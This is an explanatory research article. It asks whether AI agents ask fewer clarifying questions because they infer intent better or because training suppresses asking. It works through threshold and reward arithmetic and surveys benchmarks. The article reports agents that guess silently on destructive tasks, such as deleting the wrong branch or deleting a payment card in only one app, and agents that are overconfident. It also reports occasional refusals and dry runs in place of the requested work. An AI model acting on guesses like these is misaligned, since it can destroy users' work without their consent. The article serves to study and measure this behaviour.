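# Better intent inference as an explanation for AI agents asking fewer questions

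## What an agent can do when a request is incomplete

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools that let it carry out tasks such as editing files, searching the web and running commands. People leave a lot unsaid when they instruct agents, as they do with colleagues. An agent can often work out the missing details from the wording of the request, the material around it and general knowledge, which is called intent inference. When the agent can't infer them, it can ask the user a clarifying question, meaning one about the goal, target, limits or preferences for the task.

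If agents come to ask fewer clarifying questions, better intent inference could explain it. More capable models correctly fill in more of what users leave out, so they need to ask less. Suppressed asking could also explain it. In that case, training has lowered the confidence below which an agent asks instead of acting (its asking threshold) or has eroded the habit of asking, so the agent guesses when it still doesn't know what the user meant.

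Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "delete the old staging branch". A branch is a parallel version of a project's code, and a staging branch holds a version on trial before release. Three branches in the project fit the description: `staging-old`, `staging-v1` and `staging-2025`. The developer means `staging-v1` and has forgotten that the others exist. This request is underspecified, because information the agent needs to do the task as the user intends is missing or open to several readings. Each such piece of information is a gap, and the only gap here is which branch to delete. A wrong guess could wipe out a colleague's unfinished work. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on similar requests in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. Their 69 families of software-operations tasks include deleting stale branches, and some versions of each instruction use wording, such as "the old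 one", that matches several candidates.

### The model and its harness

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools and instructions and connects it to the user. When the model writes a command, such as one that lists the project's branches, the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next command, and this repeats until the model ends its turn with a message to the user.

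The meaning of "harness" varies slightly between sources. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses it for only the loop, and uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broader sense, which covers all of these parts, is more useful for discussing how often an agent asks questions because any of them can affect it.

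The harness can greatly change how often a model asks questions. Ji and colleagues ran Codex-5.1-mini on the same tasks in two harnesses. It asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, an open alternative. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking an obvious option, perhaps through a dedicated tool, but they did not test this by adding or removing one. The rate for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 differed much less (38.3% in OpenCode and 44.5% in Anthropic's Claude Code), so the model plainly matters as well.

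Developers can also change an agent's behavior with a paragraph of instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for programmers, warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For developers who want it to continue instead, the guide provides sample instructions to make assumptions that the user can reverse, state them, and keep working. It also provides sample instructions to check with the user before doing anything irreversible or destructive, which would include deleting a branch.

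### What the training rewards

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that behavior which earned a high score becomes more likely. In the older form that developers used for chatbots, the model writes one reply, receives one score, and the episode is over. Agentic reinforcement learning stretches the episode out: the model takes many steps with tools, and the reward depends on the result. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ as

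$$R(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{task}} & \text{on completing the task} \\ r_{\text{sub}}(s_t, a_t) & \text{for progress at a single step} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training then pushes the model toward the largest expected sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for somewhat less.

Whether a model can be rewarded for asking the user a question depends on how developers specify those terms. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), the model can either call a tool or finish with an answer, and the reward depends on whether that answer matches the correct one. There is no user to ask, and a model that finished with a clarifying question would presumably score nothing, since the question wouldn't match the correct answer. Other training environments could differ, because the general scheme allows messages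 from a user along the way, and a developer could reward a question that led to a better result.

Before agents of this kind existed, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that chatbots seldom ask because of how companies collect human ratings. Raters compare single replies, so a complete answer based on assumptions about what the user meant can look better than a question that helps only a turn later.

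### Several readings, or a missing fact

An ambiguous request has more than one reading. "The old staging branch" could mean any of three branches, and each reading gives the agent a complete task. A request with missing information has one clear reading but lacks a fact the agent needs. *QuestBench* (2025), a set of test problems, includes a simple example in which Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to work out how many she has now. Nobody can do that without the starting number. Similarly, the developer could request "delete all staging branches past the cutoff date" in a project where no one has set a cutoff.

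Some researchers use "underspecified" only for missing information. Ji and colleagues also apply it to vague references, and this broader use is more practical because people can describe many real gaps either way. For example, they could say that the staging request has three readings or that it lacks a branch name.

The distinction does affect how easily an agent notices the problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that missing information is harder to detect than ambiguity. Competing readings are present in the request, but a missing fact leaves no trace there, and a model can silently fill in a value and answer confidently. The staging request doesn't fit this argument well, because the word "the" implies a single branch and nothing in the sentence shows that there are two others. An agent that searches for "staging" and stops at the first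 match won't discover the ambiguity. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *LHAW* when they removed details from complete tasks. Agents often made confident mistakes when a detail was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file", while deleting the detail outright may have made it easier to notice that something was missing.

Either kind of gap may be recoverable, meaning the agent could fill it correctly from material it can access. The gap in the staging request is recoverable if a message from last week records that the team has retired `staging-v1`, but not if the developer made that decision without writing it down.

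### Five responses

Faced with the three branches, an agent can do one of five things, or several in turn.

1. Look for the answer. The agent reads the branch histories, the deployment settings and earlier messages for signs of which branch is out of use.
2. Ask. It names the three branches and asks the developer which one to delete.
3. State an assumption. It deletes `staging-v1` and reports that it took "old" to mean the branch with the oldest last change.
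4. Assume silently. It deletes a branch and reports that the job is done.
5. Stop. It deletes nothing and asks nothing. It may refuse, or hand back a plan or a list of commands that it would have run.

Looking for the missing information usually takes little effort, and it can save the agent from guessing. If the agent doesn't find it, it has to respond in another way. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied three deep research agents, which search the web at length and write reports with citations. When the researchers removed the key details from a query, the agents searched more broadly and found more new documents. But they made no greater use of those documents in their later searches, and more of their search terms came from neither the query nor anything they had found. A long search is therefore poor evidence that the agent found out what the user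 wanted.

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking the user a question: it breaks their concentration, work stops until they reply, and they lose trust if questions come too often. The next section discusses when a question is worth asking despite these drawbacks. Some of the waiting can be avoided, since OpenAI describes a tool that lets the model send a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the reply. A clarifying question also differs from a permission prompt, the request for approval that many harnesses show before a command runs. With a permission prompt, the user can only approve or reject what the agent has already chosen to do. People also stop reading these prompts, and Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of them.

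Stating an assumption gives the user a chance to catch an error. In the staging case, that chance comes after the deletion, so it helps only if someone still has a copy of the work. Stating an assumption also doesn't make it more likely to be right. In three of four comparisons by Wen and colleagues, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers in which the agent showed no sign of noticing a gap. They suggest that agents notice severe gaps and overlook mild ones, in which case the stated assumptions were harder to get right.

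The term "silent assumption" covers both well-founded and arbitrary choices. It applies to an agent that acts on last week's message about `staging-v1` without mentioning it, and to one that takes the first name on the list. It applies whether or not the agent noticed that there was a choice.

Agents rarely refused outright in the five pairings of model and harness that Ji and colleagues tested, doing so in at most 2.5% of runs. Plans, dry runs and similar half-measures were far more common in some pairings, reaching 25.7% of runs for Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode, the harness in which it asked less. These half-measures don't harm any branch, but the developer may not learn what the agent was missing.

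### When silence is right

People leave things out for good reason. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, put the reason in terms of information theory. Let $H[M]$ be a listener's uncertainty about what a speaker means, in bits, and $H[M \mid C]$ the average uncertainty that remains once the listener knows the context. Whenever context is informative about meaning,

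$$H[M \mid C] < H[M]$$

and a speaker who spells everything out is repeating what the listener already has. With three equally likely branches, the agent's uncertainty is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. If the deployment settings make `staging-v1` 90% likely and the other two 5% each, about 0.57 bits remain. Had they settled the matter completely, a question would only have wasted the developer's time. Gaps that agents can close do occur: Pu and colleagues label a gap "benign" when an agent succeeds without the missing detail on every trial.

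The argument rests on the researchers' explicit assumption that speaker and listener have similar knowledge and a similar ability to use context. Colleagues who sat in the same meeting meet that condition fairly well. An agent that can see only the repository may not, in which case a request that would be clear to a teammate leaves out information the agent needs.

Users also omit details because they don't yet know that those details matter. Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which junior researchers had reworded a query after reading a research agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final query added information missing from the first, most often a limit on scope such as a time period or a place. These cases show that the agent couldn't have inferred some of what users left out. The sample can't be used to estimate how often omissions do harm, because it includes only people who saw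 a need to reword.

### What a count of questions leaves open

The question rate, the share of tasks on which an agent asks at least one clarifying question, can't distinguish between the two explanations. One agent might read the deployment settings, learn that `staging-v1` is out of use and delete it, while another deletes a branch at random. Over thirty requests of this kind, both would have a question rate of zero, but the first would delete the right branch every time and the second about ten times.

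A higher rate of asking questions is also hard to interpret. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for teaching agents when to ask, compares several methods on a mixture of vague and complete instructions. Some methods asked about the vague instructions at similar rates but differed substantially in how accurately they judged whether a question was necessary.

A single correct result also doesn't show whether an agent knew the answer or made an educated guess, because such guesses are often right. Huang and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice medical questions with limited information about the patient and didn't let it ask for more. It still chose correctly 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the set of questions, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full information.

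A low question rate doesn't show that agents are asking fewer questions than before. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-v4 asked questions in 1.7% of runs, but earlier DeepSeek models could have asked just as rarely. Establishing a decline requires measuring an older and a newer agent on the same tasks. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI describes GPT-5.4 as doing what the user asked "with less back and forth", but that phrase covers corrections and follow-up requests as well as clarifying questions.

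Even a real fall in the number of questions may have nothing to do with the model. If a company moved Codex-5.1-mini from the Codex harness to OpenCode and got the rates that Ji and colleagues measured, it would see questions drop by two thirds, although the model had not become better at inferring what users want or been trained further to ask less.

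## How each explanation works and what it predicts

An agent that minimizes the total trouble caused by its questions and wrong guesses still leaves many questions unasked. Before judging a drop in the number of questions, it helps to work out how many such an agent would ask.

### When a question is worth asking

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's best reading of a request is right, $L$ the cost to the user if the agent acts on a wrong reading, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the agent acts at once, the user loses $L$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)L$. If it asks, the cost is $c$, assuming that the answer removes the error. Asking is therefore cheaper when

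$$(1-p)L > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

The right-hand side is the best asking threshold. Suppose the developer would need 60 minutes to repair the damage from deleting the wrong staging branch, and answering a question would take 6 minutes, including the time to get back to other work. The threshold is then $1 - 6/60 = 0.9$, so the agent should ask if it is less than 90% likely to be right.

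Intent inference raises $p$. An agent that knows nothing about the three branches gives each a chance of one third and should ask. Suppose it then finds that the deployment settings no longer mention `staging-v1`, which is 18 times as likely if the developer means `staging-v1` as if they mean either of the other branches. By Bayes' rule the odds become 18:1:1, which puts $p$ at 0.9, where asking and acting are equally good choices. If the agent also finds a message about retiring the branch, and that message is another ten times as likely under the same reading, $p$ rises to about 0.99 and a question would waste the developer's time. A more capable agent may find more clues like these, or learn more from each one. Suppressed asking doesn't change $p$, but lowers the threshold for acting or stops the agent from considering a question at all.

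The rule is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft system that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing below one threshold, went ahead above a higher one, and asked in between. Each threshold was the probability at which the responses on either side of it had the same expected value. The thresholds depended on the situation. For example, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so the system should be more certain before opening one.

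Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a more general version to language models. Let $V(b)$ be the expected value of the best action given the agent's beliefs $b$ about what the user wants. A question $q$ could bring various answers $y$, each leading to updated beliefs $b_y$. The value of the question is the improvement it should bring on average:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

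The agent asks when this value exceeds the cost of the question. In the simple case, $V(b)$ is $-(1-p)L$ and an answer raises it to zero, so the value of asking is $(1-p)L$, as before. Under the general formula, uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question. An agent may not know whether the developer wants `staging-v1` gone to save space or to avoid confusion, but it would delete the same branch either way, so the answer has no value.

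### When a lower threshold is correct

The best confidence threshold for stopping questions falls as the penalty per question rises. Dong and colleagues tested this with Gemini-2.5-Flash on guessing games about animals and medical diagnoses. Of the simple policies they compared, asking until the model was 90% confident did best when the penalty was 0.01 or 0.02. Stopping at 50% confidence did best at 0.10, and never asking did best at 0.20.

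The best threshold also falls when mistakes do less harm, for instance because the user can easily correct them. Suppose the user notices every wrong guess, and correcting it takes no longer than answering a question would have. Guessing first is then never worse than asking, because the user has to respond only when the guess is wrong. This argument applies only to mistakes that the user can undo. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an agent that estimates the value of asking and of acting before each turn. When a simulated user could correct its answers to ambiguous factual questions, the agent asked fewer questions than the other methods they compared and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting corrections.

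Unreliable answers similarly lower the threshold below which the agent should ask. *CAPTURE (2026)*, a paper on agents that remember their users' preferences, includes a model in which replies are wrong with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. In the terms used here, the expected loss from asking is then $c + \varepsilon L$, and the threshold becomes $1 - c/L - \varepsilon$. If 5% of the developer's replies are wrong, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

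The value of asking can also change during a task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats asking mid-task as another value-of-information problem and notes that the theory predicts timing will matter. In the staging case, a question is useful until the agent deletes a branch.

A falling threshold therefore isn't always a fault. It is one only if it ends up lower than the user's costs justify.

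### Two ways to ask half as often

Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks, with $L = 60$ minutes and $c = 6$ minutes throughout. Its best reading has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, an 80% chance on 30, and a 50% chance on the other 30. With a threshold of 0.9, it asks on the 60 tasks in the two lower groups and acts without asking on the other 40, with 2 expected errors. The questions take 360 minutes and the errors take 120, for a total of 480.

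Now suppose a new version is better at inference, so its chance of being right on the middle group rises from 80% to 95%. It asks on only 30 tasks and acts without asking on 70, with 3.5 expected errors. The total time lost falls to 390 minutes (180 to questions and 210 to errors).

Suppose instead that inference stays the same and the threshold falls to 0.7. The agent also asks on 30 tasks, but it guesses on the middle group, with an 80% chance of being right on each task. The expected number of errors is 8, and the total time lost rises to 660 minutes.

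Errors increase under both explanations, because each question the agent skips leaves one more task it might get wrong. A rise in errors after a fall in questions therefore doesn't by itself show which explanation is correct.

The error rate on tasks the agent does without asking is more informative. It stays at 5% with better inference and rises to 11.4% with the lower threshold. But better inference can raise it too. If it had lifted the middle group only to 91%, the agent would expect 4.7 errors on the 70 tasks it did without asking, or 6.7%, and the total time lost would still have fallen, to 462 minutes. The increase is limited, because an agent that correctly estimates its chances of being right and acts only when they are above 90% can't expect to be wrong on more than 10% of those tasks.

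An agent can also stay under that limit while guessing too often if enough of its tasks are easy. With another 100 tasks at 99%, the agent with the lower threshold would be wrong on 9 of 170 unasked tasks, or 5.3%. A better test is to count errors only on the 30 tasks in the middle group, where the agents stopped asking questions. The agent with better inference would make 1.5 errors there on average, compared with 6 for the agent with the lower threshold.

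Total time lost is the clearest measure of whether an agent asks the right amount, but calculating it requires knowing how long a wrong reading wastes ($L$) and how long a question takes ($c$). If a wrong reading wasted only 20 minutes, the best threshold would be $1 - 6/20 = 0.7$, and the version that looked reckless would be asking the right amount. It would lose 340 minutes in total, compared with 400 for the original. The same agent could therefore ask too little for one user and the right amount for another.

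### When the agent misjudges its chances

The examples so far assume that the agent knows its true chance of being right. A real agent has only an estimate, which may be too high. If the original agent wrongly believed it was 95% likely to be right on the middle group, it would keep its threshold of 0.9, ask on 30 tasks and make 8 errors, the same as the agent whose threshold had fallen to 0.7. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets of tasks, with each of three methods of measuring its confidence.

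Growing overconfidence is distinct from both better inference and a lower threshold. It has the same effect on the user as suppressed asking, but the remedy is different because the agent has to become less confident in its interpretation before a sensible threshold can help.

Correcting the opposite mistake, underconfidence, can reduce questions in a way that looks like better inference. Suppose an older agent was right 95% of the time on the middle group but believed it was right only 80% of the time. A newer version that estimated its accuracy correctly would ask half as often, which would benefit users even though it was no better at working out what they want.

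The simple rule works well when a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes automated decisions in which a mistake is ten times as bad as passing the case to a person, so the confidence threshold is 0.9, as in the staging case. For one model with well-calibrated confidence, this threshold gave an average loss of 0.248 per decision, compared with 0.234 for a threshold fitted to data.

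### How training can reward guessing

The argument that training suppresses questions starts from tasks on which no user is available. Suppose the agent earns 1 for the right result and 0 for anything else, and a question ends the attempt. Asking earns 0, while guessing earns $p$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that the guess is right. Guessing therefore earns more whenever $p$ is above 0, even if it is only 1%, so the agent learns a threshold of zero for guessing instead of asking.

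*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) analyzes what it calls binary grading, in which every response scores 0 or 1 and declining to answer always scores 0. It proves that declining is never the model's best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. The paper is about factual errors and sets aside cases that depend on hidden context, such as a user who says "phones" and means landlines. But the proof requires only that the model be unsure which answers the grader will accept, so it also applies to a model that is unsure what the user meant. Nine of the ten popular tests that the paper reviews use binary grading. One of them is SWE-bench, a programming test in which a code change either passes the project's automated tests or doesn't.

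The way developers turn scores into training shows how the pressure builds up. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, start from a common method called group relative policy optimization. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Suppose that in a group of eight, two attempts ask a question and six guess, three of them correctly. The mean reward is 0.375. Each correct guess gets a value of about +1.29, while each wrong guess and each question gets −0.77. Guesses average +0.26, so the model shifts toward guessing even though half of its guesses were wrong. If the model has already stopped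 asking, no attempt contains a question and these scores give it no reason to start again.

An environment without a user discourages questions less if an unanswered question doesn't end the attempt. The agent can ask, get no reply, and guess one step later. If training multiplies later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, asking first earns $\gamma p$ instead of $p$. Guessing immediately still earns more, but only by $(1-\gamma)p$.

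A penalty for wrong answers would remove the incentive for agents to guess even when they are unlikely to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that a correct answer should earn 1 point and a wrong one lose $t/(1-t)$ points, which makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. For $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points. The staging example has the same ratio, since a correct guess saves the developer 6 minutes compared with a question and a wrong guess loses 54. But in an environment without a user, an agent with this penalty learns at most when to stop. It can't learn that asking a question can lead to a better result.

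### Training with a user who answers

Developers can supply the missing user with a second language model, which knows what the user wants and answers the agent's questions. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, do this for ambiguous factual questions. Their reward is

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times (\text{questions asked}) - \beta \times (\text{words in the answer})$$

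If we ignore length for now and accuracy runs from 0 to 1, guessing earns $p$. Asking once earns $1 - \alpha$ if the reply settles the matter, so asking is better when $p < 1 - \alpha$. The penalty $\alpha$ corresponds to $c/L$, and a penalty of 0.1 would teach the model the threshold of 0.9 from the staging example. The researchers include the penalties in the model's instructions and vary them during training, so that one model learns to ask more when the penalty for questions is low and less when it is high.

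Even with such a user, training can favor guessing if the model learns only from its best attempts. Suppose a question has three equally likely readings and the model guesses ten times. The probability that at least one guess is right is $1-(2/3)^{10}$, or about 98%, and a right guess outscores every attempt that was penalized for asking a question. A model trained on the top-scoring attempt would learn to guess. Berant and colleagues avoid this by averaging the reward for each course of action over all the readings before they select examples.

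The penalty for asking also affects which kinds of questions the agent learns to ask. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the agent gets a vague version of a request and the simulated user gets the full one. The agent loses nothing for a question the user can answer from the full version, 0.1 for one the user can't answer from it, and 0.5 for one that would require the user to read documentation or code. The agent therefore benefits from asking useful questions whenever it has any real doubt, while the penalties push it to look up technical details itself. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) instead deducts 0.04 for every question, with separate penalties for repetition and for asking several questions at once.

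Some rewards encourage questions directly. Li and colleagues add 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous query and subtract 0.3 when it answers one without asking, so asking starts with a 0.6 advantage over guessing. They also subtract 0.3 for a question about a clear query. This kind of training requires labels showing which queries are ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues suspected that ratings of single replies discourage questions, so they compare the results after the user has answered. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer is preferred, which amounts to a very small penalty for asking.

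*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability the model assigns to the true goal. Not asking gets a reward of zero. The method needs a strict simulated user, because one that reveals the goal in response to any vague question lets the model get the reward without learning to ask about what is missing.

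Adding a user to training therefore does not guarantee that the agent will ask at the right times. The agent learns to guess if the penalty for asking is too high and to ask too many questions if it is too low. Experiments that vary the reward can measure how large these effects are.

### How both can happen at once

When an agent trains without a user, the same reward can both improve inference and suppress questions. The agent earns $p$ on average when it guesses, so more accurate guesses raise its score. The table applies two rewards to the 100 tasks. In the first, nobody answers and a question earns 0. In the second, a simulated user answers, and each question reduces the reward by 0.1.

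| Agent | Questions | Expected errors | Cost to user (minutes) | Training score, no user | Training score, user answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 2 | 480 | 38 | 92 |
| Better inference | 30 | 3.5 | 390 | 66.5 | 93.5 |
| Threshold lowered to 0.7 | 30 | 8 | 660 | 62 | 89 |
| Never asks | 0 | 23 | 1,380 | 77 | 77 |
| Better inference, never asks | 0 | 18.5 | 1,110 | 81.5 | 81.5 |

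When the evaluation includes no user, the agent that infers better and never asks scores highest, even though it burdens users nearly three times as much as the agent that infers better and still asks. When the evaluation includes a user who answers, and each question lowers the score by the right amount, the scores rank all five agents in the same order as their burden on users.

The last agent also shows that both explanations can be true at once. It asks 60 fewer questions than the original. Better inference accounts for the 30 in the middle group, where the agent now has a 95% chance of being right without asking. Suppression accounts for the other 30, on tasks where the agent has only a 50% chance of being right and still needs to ask but doesn't. For a real agent, the aim is to estimate how much of the fall each explanation accounts for.

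Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. They trained Qwen3-8B only on complete problems, with a reward for correct answers. Its score on school mathematics rose from 83.7% to 93.9%, but its score for handling problems with a missing premise fell from 22.8 to 8.7. The result shows that one round of training can make a model more capable and also worse at dealing with missing information, although solving mathematics problems is a different skill from inferring what a user wants.

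### Four predictions

The first prediction is about assumption accuracy, which is how often the agent matches the user's intent when it fills a gap without asking. If better inference explains the drop in questions, the newer agent should do well on tasks where the older one would have asked, and clearly better than the older one would have done by guessing (95% instead of 80% in the example). If suppression explains the drop, the older agent should be about as accurate when forced to guess as the newer one is when it doesn't ask.

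But low accuracy doesn't show that training was the cause. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions about ambiguous queries when set to reason for longer, while its answers improved only a little and unevenly. They used the same model at every setting, so training can't explain the difference.

The explanations also differ in whether the agent notices gaps. An agent that asks less because it infers more should still notice when clues are missing. If someone removes the deployment settings and last week's message, it should go back to asking which branch to delete. An agent with a lower threshold for acting may notice the three branches, judge itself 75% likely to be right, and delete one anyway. An agent that has lost the habit of asking may not look for other readings, and an overconfident one may find them but dismiss them too quickly. Whether the agent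 noticed a gap is weaker evidence when it guessed right, because people often fill obvious gaps without being aware of it, and a capable model may do the same.

A third difference is how much the user's answer would have helped. On each task in the middle group, an answer would save the agent with better inference 3 minutes on average (5% of 60), which is less than the 6 minutes asking takes. It would save the agent with the lower threshold 12 minutes. These figures assume the agent asks about the right thing. In a household planning test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method nearly matched a policy of always asking, with about one eleventh as many questions. An agent may therefore ask fewer questions simply because it chooses them better, especially if researchers count every question instead of the share of tasks with at least one.

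Finally, how often the agent asks should depend on the stakes. If a wrong reading wasted 600 minutes instead of 60, the best threshold would rise to 0.99, and an agent that had only become better at inference should ask on all 100 tasks. An agent with a fixed threshold of 0.7 would still ask on 30, and one that had lost the habit of asking would ask on none. Training without a user gives an agent no reason to ask more when the stakes are higher, because a wrong guess scores 0 whether it would have deleted a colleague's work or misnamed a file.

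The stakes test can miss some suppression. An agent that treats each question as if it cost 18 minutes instead of 6 would have a threshold of 0.7 when a mistake costs 60 minutes. When a mistake costs 600 minutes, its threshold would be 0.97, so it too would ask on all 100 tasks. Agents may also have failed to respond to stakes before they began asking fewer questions. Berant and colleagues found that even strong models didn't adapt to stated costs when given only instructions and examples, without the special training. Researchers therefore need to compare the older and newer agents at several levels of stakes.

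They also need to check which tasks the additional questions are about. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests models with rules that set a confidence threshold below which they should decline to answer. Its title suggests that a model can decline without following that threshold. Similarly, an agent could ask more questions when the stakes rise but ask them about the wrong tasks.

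| What to measure | If better inference explains the fall | If suppressed asking explains the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption accuracy | The newer agent guesses well where the older one would have asked, and better than the older one would have guessed | The newer agent guesses no better there than the older one would have |
| Noticing gaps | The agent notices gaps that it can't fill, and asks about them | The agent notices such gaps and guesses anyway, or no longer notices them |
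| Value of an answer | An answer would seldom change the result, and would save less than the question costs | An answer would often change the result, and would save more than the question costs |
| Sensitivity to stakes | The agent asks more when a mistake would cost more | The agent asks about as rarely when a mistake would cost more, or responds too weakly |

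## Choosing test tasks: when context is enough to settle what the user meant

Testing these predictions requires incomplete requests, and the choice of what to leave out can determine the result. An agent that never asks questions can look excellent if the project's files contain every missing answer, but it will look reckless if only the user knows them.

### Three kinds of gap

An agent can fill some gaps in a request by checking the available records. Other gaps aren't answered in any record, but the agent can predict the answer from convention because most people who make such a request want the same thing. Only the user knows the answer to the rest.

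| Kind of gap | Example | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable by looking | A message from last week records that the team retired `staging-v1` | Finds the message and deletes the branch |
| Predictable from convention | The developer asks for a new change log and doesn't say how to order it | Puts the newest entry first |
| Known only to the user | The developer decided on `staging-v1` without writing it down | Asks |

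The kind of gap depends on the harness as well as the request. If the agent can't read the team's messages, only the user can fill the first gap in the table.

Developers already give agents similar advice. *Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)*, a change to the planning instructions for OpenAI's Codex, tells the agent to search for "discoverable facts" before asking and to ask early about preferences. D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPTS*, a framework for designing agents at Meta, go further and define personalization as working out a user's intent without having to ask. But they also want the agent to ask whenever uncertainty could change the outcome. A fair test therefore has to reward agents both for inferring intent and for recognizing when they need to ask.

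A test can't reward inference if only the user can fill the gaps in its tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, with 300 programming and database tasks that each have three to five gaps. The researchers kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions. With all the information, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86.0% of the database tasks. When it had to decide for itself whether to ask, its questions covered 14.0% of the gaps and it solved 5.3% of the tasks. This is clear evidence that it asked too little. But an agent that became much better at reading context would gain almost nothing on this test, because the researchers removed whatever context could have helped.

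A test made only of recoverable gaps has the opposite weakness, because an agent that always looks and never asks could get a perfect score. The test would never show what that agent does when the search turns up nothing, which is when suppressed asking causes harm. Such a test can still catch an agent that doesn't look. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures on a test of everyday app tasks and found that in 11 the agent had acted before getting information it needed. One agent, told to delete a payment card across several apps, deleted it in one and assumed that the others didn't store any.

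### A test with both

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines recoverable gaps with gaps that only the user can fill. Its 130 phone tasks all involve one fictional person, whose 3,051 past activities the agent can read. If this person says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations show which restaurant, but only the user can supply the time and the number of guests. Human reviewers checked each gap and labeled it as one kind or the other.

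The seven agents satisfied 62% to 76% of the criteria that depended on recoverable details, but only 21% to 51% of those that depended on details known only to the user. No agent asked about more than 44% of the details known only to the user, or averaged more than 0.35 questions per task.

The researchers also varied how much history an agent could read, and the results are the most direct evidence that context can replace questions. Qwen3.8-27B satisfied about 35% of the criteria for recoverable details with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events. As the benign explanation predicts, agents asked fewer questions when they received more history, and a larger share of those questions were necessary.

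But the same change also reduced the share of details known only to the user that Qwen3.8-27B asked about, from 33.6% to 21.2%. The model was the same throughout, so training can't explain the drop. Having a lot of information about a person may make an agent too confident about things the information doesn't cover. An agent given access to more files could therefore ask fewer questions both because the files answer some of them and because it is too confident about what the files leave out.

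These scores don't transfer directly to real users. Where the history gave weak or mixed evidence of a preference, the reviewers edited the history until the preference was clear, which makes inference easier than it would be with most people's records. For details only the user knew, they chose answers that differed from the app's defaults where possible, so an agent couldn't succeed by accepting the default. That makes guessing harder than it often is, since many defaults exist because most people want them. The test therefore provides little evidence about how agents handle gaps they can fill from convention.

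### Meeting requirements that nobody stated

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how often a model does what a developer would want when the developer's instructions don't mention it. The three tasks were giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task, they drew up 20 plausible requirements, such as mentioning visa rules or starting with a short summary. Some came from instructions that developers had published. A language model proposed the others, either by imagining what could go wrong or by examining the mistakes of smaller models. The researchers kept the proposals that at least one of three human annotators considered important.

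They then wrote instructions that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements, rotating the selection so that every requirement was stated equally often. Three models (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini) responded to these instructions on a range of inputs, and automated checks recorded which requirements each response met. In a human-reviewed sample, the checks agreed with the reviewer 95.6% of the time.

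The main result was that models could "guess" an unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases. Each case combines one requirement, one model and one set of instructions, and it counted as a correct guess only if at least 98% of the responses met the requirement. The share of individual responses that met an unstated requirement was higher than 41.1%. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, responses met unstated requirements 59.5% of the time on average, but only 25.1% of cases reached the 98% threshold.

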